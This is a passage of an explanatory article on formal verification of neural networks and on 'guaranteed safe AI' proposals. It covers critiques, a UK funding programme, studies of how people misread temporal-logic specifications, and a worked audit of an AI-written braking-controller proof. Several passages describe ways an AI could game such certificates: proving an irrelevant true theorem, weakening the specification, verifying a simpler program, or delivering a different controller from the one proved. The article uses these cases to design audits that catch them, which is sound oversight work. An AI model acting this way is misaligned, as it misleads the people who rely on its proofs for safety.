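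These methods are not yet routine. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number of cases, and so the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every competitor as a "longer term goal".

A checked proof would expose the bugs that Zhou and colleagues found, but it would not by itself account for rounding in the deployed network. Murray's 24 false MNIST certificates came from a certifier that calculated correctly but assumed exact arithmetic, and a checker that made the same assumption would have approved them.

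### Inputs outside the ball

Even a certificate that accounts for rounding covers only the ε-ball. A person would hardly notice a handwritten digit shifting sideways by one pixel, but the shift can change pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white. That is a change of 1, when ε may be 0.1, so the certificate doesn't apply to the shifted image.

Some of the competition's problems describe more realistic changes. One set covers the images that a robot's camera could capture after a very small movement, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot moving at one metre per second travels in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Another set uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of a digit. This allows much larger changes, but the proof covers only the slants that the second network can produce, so somebody has to check whether those resemble real handwriting.

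Training a network to be certifiable over a larger ball can also reduce its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one network trained for an ε of 2/255 classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0 per cent. For a network of the same design trained for 8/255, which is only 3 per cent of the brightness range, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

A certificate does not show that the network's answer is right. In one of Murray's tests, on particle physics data, the exact-arithmetic method certified 82.9 per cent of the test points, but only 62.7 per cent were both certified and correctly classified. About a fifth of the test points therefore had a certificate for a wrong answer.

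Verifiers can prove more useful properties when the inputs are few and have a clear meaning. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. Engineers can specify a range of dangerous situations and try to prove that the network never gives a particular bad instruction in any of them. Each network has only 300 neurons, far fewer than the AI systems that some proposals would certify as a whole. For image classifiers, nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so the usual certificate covers an existing picture and slight variations of it.

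## Auditing a safety certificate written by an AI

A robustness certificate covers slightly altered versions of one input. Some researchers want certificates that cover much more, including how an AI system's actions affect the people and things around it. Such a certificate would need a mathematical description of part of the world, and an AI system would probably write most of the proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

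The best-known proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, for example, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They want developers of dangerous systems to have to demonstrate safety, as makers of aircraft do. A demonstration would have three components:

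- The *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be an unreadable simulator that a machine learned from data, a model that human experts have fully audited, or one derived from the laws of physics. For verifiers, the most rigorous level is a proof short enough for people to follow. Dalrymple and colleagues think the next level down is good enough, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that nobody could read.

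They accept that world models contain errors, and a footnote gives a simple way to allow for them. If a specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. A 99 per cent guarantee over a million steps would require an ε of about one in 100 million. Someone also has to justify the value of ε separately, because the proof doesn't establish it.

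### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. They want hardware that cannot run a program without a proof of compliance. For example, to stop a terrorist from making a virus, they would have DNA synthesis machines, drones and data-centre chips all require proofs of safety before acting. An AI could write the programs and the proofs but not the proof checker. People would control the specification, with help from AI.

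One argument for these certificates is that "even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". That holds in mathematics, but people rely on a program to check the proof, and that program can be wrong. In July 2026, two Lean checkers accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An AI could also mislead people by proving a true theorem that doesn't establish that the system is safe.

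Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that holds in every situation the axioms allow. A computer has finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI might find it. This is right for a fully described machine, since checking every state would count as a proof. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the machine has a flaw. The argument also applies only to the machine as described. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

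In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps would be writing programs in a form that allows proof and finding the proofs. AI systems now do both on a large scale. That leaves the specification and the world model, which critics had expected to be the main difficulty.

### Critics and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers the critics. Andrew Dickson, one of the two main critics it discusses, argues that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers used formal verification on the lander's software but had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

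An inexact model can still support a safety guarantee if it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is correct whether the real figure is 20 or 45. If the system is safe in every case such a model allows, it is safe in reality.

This answers the demand for precision well, but somebody still has to establish that the model leaves nothing out. A model of the WPA2 handshake omitted key installation, so the proof based on it was valid but did not reveal a serious flaw.

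The two sides also disagree about viruses. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. The reply proposes a cautious shortcut of checking whether any protein made by the virus could help it enter a human cell, and forbidding the DNA sequence if so. This would also ban some useful gene therapies and is, by the reply's own account, too hard for now. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the other main critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, says that proposals of this kind ask for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Even if the shortcut worked, it would cover only one kind of harm, because a sequence that codes for a toxin could be dangerous without helping any virus enter a cell.

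Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can show that nobody has swapped the software, but not that a sensor or brake behaves as the model assumes.

Some researchers who use proof assistants worry that when a program is too complicated to verify, an AI may write a simpler version and prove that correct instead, although the bugs were probably in the complicated parts. People can demand a model that includes the original program, the compiler, the chip and the physical surroundings, but every added detail lengthens the formal statement that people have to read.

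In the reply, the co-author recommends the approach for things that scientists already understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. The co-author also doesn't promise "100% safety". This position is much more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro's. The co-author also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. That is an advantage if somebody then checks them.

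### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most direct attempt to put the proposal into practice, a £59 million programme called *Safeguarded AI*, which Dalrymple led. The programme set out to build, among other things, a shared platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates.

In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had come to think he would probably select none of the applicants, because ordinary commercial models seemed likely to gain many of the necessary abilities soon.

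Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, has since taken over. ARIA says the work is shifting towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in everyday use, including the code on millions of Android devices.

This brings the programme closer to what its critics already support. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to produce verified software, but says it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". Models of software are also easier to check than models of viruses, because engineers can run the real program and the model on the same inputs.

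### Can people tell what a specification means?

All these plans rely on people to read the specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that said people could easily interpret specifications written in temporal logic, a language for statements about time. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone except their own authors.

Siu and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag played by robots on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a set of rules for the blue team, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that they were invalid because no plan could obey them, or that they were invalid because some plan that obeyed them could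 lose. Participants saw the rules as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

Participants got 45 per cent right on average. Half of the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people found one winning plan and stopped looking. This is the worst kind of mistake in a safety audit, because the auditor's job is to find the plan that loses.

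Participants who knew formal methods scored higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Most people preferred the English text to the formula, but it didn't measurably improve their answers. Participants had only brief training in an unfamiliar task, so professional auditors might do much better than 45 per cent. The bias towards answering "valid" is harder to dismiss, because Siu and colleagues found signs of it in other researchers' data too.

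Some of that data came from Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*. Their project began at a research talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They used answers from 90 students to develop test questions, which they then gave to three more groups:

| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
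|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |

People who wrote formulas most often left out the word "always". Suppose that once an obstacle appears, a car's brakes must stay on. The correct formula is:

`always (obstacle => always brake)`

If the first "always" is missing, the rule applies only if there is an obstacle at the very start. If the second is missing, the brakes have to be on only while the obstacle is in view. Either mistake weakens the specification, which makes the controller easier to prove correct. *Right or Wrong* (2024) found a similar pattern among beginners. They wrote only 37 per cent of properties correctly in the logic they handled best, and their mistakes in more complicated logics often made the properties too permissive.

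Better tools can help. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic did well at using a special interface to ask formal questions about an AI agent's behaviour. A small survey in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) found that people read formulas faster and more accurately when the formulas had a hierarchical structure. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the AI that writes a formula explain each part of it, and discusses drawing the formula as a timeline. However, if the AI misunderstood the requirement, its explanation may contain the same error.

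These tools mostly help people understand what a formula means. Deciding whether the formula is enough to keep anyone safe is a separate task, which Siu's participants found very hard. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications, with examples of the behaviour each allows, and asking which one is right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases in which two proposed specifications give different answers.

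### A certificate for a braking controller

An invented example shows how an audit could use these ideas. An AI system writes a controller for a car's emergency brakes, with a proof that the car stops within 40 metres of detecting an obstacle at any speed up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). In the model, the brakes are assumed to engage within 0.5 seconds and then slow the car at 8 m/s² or more.

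In half a second at top speed, the car travels 10 metres. Braking from speed v at a constant rate b takes another v²/2b metres, which is 400/16, or 25. The total is 35 metres, so the theorem is true with 5 metres to spare.

On a wet road the brakes might manage only 4 m/s². The braking distance is then 400/8, or 50 metres, and the total is 60. After 40 metres the car would still be travelling at about 45 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it applies only when the brakes can achieve 8 m/s², and no proof checker would object. An audit has to cover everything in this table:

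| Part | Who checks it | Tool or test | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Safety engineers, before the AI starts | Sample runs and deliberately wrong versions | Whether 40 metres is short enough |
| Hypotheses and axioms | An auditor who didn't write them | The axiom report, and an example that satisfies every hypothesis | Whether 0.5 seconds and 8 m/s² are reasonable worst cases |
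| Steps of the proof | A machine | Lean's comparator | Nothing |
| Checking program | Its developers | Independent checkers | Whether the checkers could share a fault |
| Program in the car | Software engineers | A verified compiler, and timing tests on the car's own computer | Whether the tests include the slowest case |
| Model of the car | Vehicle engineers | Braking tests with different roads, loads and tyres | Which conditions the car will meet |

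### Fixing the specification first

People should write the specification and the model before the AI starts work, in a file that it can't change. Otherwise, even without intending to deceive anyone, the AI could make its task easier, for example by raising a limit from 40 metres to 70 or adding the assumption that the road is dry.

The wording also needs care, because "within 40 metres of detecting an obstacle" leaves unclear when detection happens. Suppose the camera takes 0.3 seconds to process an image, and timing in the model starts only when the controller receives the camera's signal. The car travels 6 metres in those 0.3 seconds, so a stopping distance of 35 metres in the model is actually 41 metres from where the car was when the obstacle appeared. A reviewer could easily miss this in a formula, but it is easier to notice in a sample run where the obstacle appears at 0 seconds, the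 signal arrives at 0.3, the brakes engage at 0.8 and the car stops after 41 metres. The reviewer then has to decide whether that run should count as safe.

The specification may still have to change. If people ask for 40 metres on every road, the AI may find that no controller can meet that requirement. It should report this and let people decide whether to lower the speed limit or cover only dry roads. They should then review the new version as carefully as the first.

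The AI writes the controller after people have written the specification, so the auditor has to add the controller's exact code to the trusted file before the final check. If the file requires only a proof that some safe controller exists, the AI could prove that with one controller and deliver another.

### Versions that should fail

The auditor next changes the certificate in ways that ought to make it false:

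- The controller never brakes.
- The brakes manage only 4 m/s², so the car needs 60 metres.
- The delay is 0.8 seconds, so the car needs 16 + 25 = 41 metres.
- The limit is 30 metres, although the car needs 35.

If the controller that never brakes passes, the formal statement may mean only that *if* the car stops, it stops within 40 metres. If the version with weak brakes passes, the theorem probably doesn't use the braking figure the way people thought. The auditor can also calculate the braking figure below which the proof should fail. With a delay of half a second, the car has 30 metres left for braking, so it must decelerate at 400/60, or about 6.7 m/s², or more. A version with 6.8 should pass and one with 6.6 should fail.

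For a wrong version, the auditor should ask the AI for a counterexample that the kernel can check, such as a run in which the car travels 60 metres. It isn't enough for the AI to report that it couldn't prove that version, since it may not have tried very hard.

This method can also expose a missing requirement. A controller that brakes all the time would pass, because it always stops the car within 40 metres, but it would be useless and could cause rear-end crashes. So the specification also needs a rule against braking without a reason. The method's weakness is that people have to think of the wrong versions, though reviewers who work separately are likely to think of more.

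Many controllers will satisfy even a good specification, and the AI's choice among them could hide something nobody thought to forbid. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, which leaves almost no room to hide anything. This would suit a problem with a single right answer, but not the design of a braking controller, which has many.

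### Checking the proof

The proof itself is now the easy part to check. The auditor runs comparator on the trusted file and the AI's proof, then rechecks the proof with independent checkers. As in Adams's audit of the Kepler proof, nobody needs to read the steps. According to Lean's manual, comparator can't check a proof that relies on calculations by compiled code, because it has no access to Lean's compiler. People should tell the AI about this restriction in advance, since it might well use such calculations to work through thousands of combinations of speed and delay.

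The certificate also covers only what happens after the car has detected the obstacle. If a neural network does the detecting, a robustness certificate isn't enough to show that the network recognises pedestrians. That evidence has to come mainly from testing.

### From the model to the road

Only measurements can show whether the brakes achieve 8 m/s². If engineers make 300 test stops and the brakes reach that figure every time, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. This holds only for conditions like those in the tests, so tests on dry roads don't show how the brakes perform in rain. Although the proof is exact, people can't be more confident in the certificate than in these measurements.

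Aviation already has rules for combining proofs with other evidence. DO-333, published in 2011, supplements DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. It lets manufacturers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. They must justify their claim that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false. They must also state and justify every assumption, including those about the computer that will run the software, and still run some tests on that computer. An auditor who applied the same standard to the car would require test results to support the figure of 8 m/s². DO-333 covers only software, so other standards deal with whether the requirements are safe.

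The manufacturer could make the certificate cover wet roads by lowering the top speed. At 16 metres per second (58 km/h), the car travels 8 metres before the brakes engage and 256/8 = 32 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The total is exactly 40 metres, which leaves no margin.

Alternatively, the car could keep its higher limit on dry roads and slow down in the wet. In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues include *runtime monitors*, programs that check during a journey whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they don't. If the braking monitor detects a slippery road only when the car brakes for an obstacle 40 metres ahead, it is too late to stop. The monitor would have to estimate the grip in advance, perhaps from a rain sensor and the way the wheels respond to gentle braking, and slow the car to 16 metres per second before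 any obstacle appears. Engineers would also have to test the monitor, because if it mistakes a wet road for a dry one, the car will again need 60 metres to stop.
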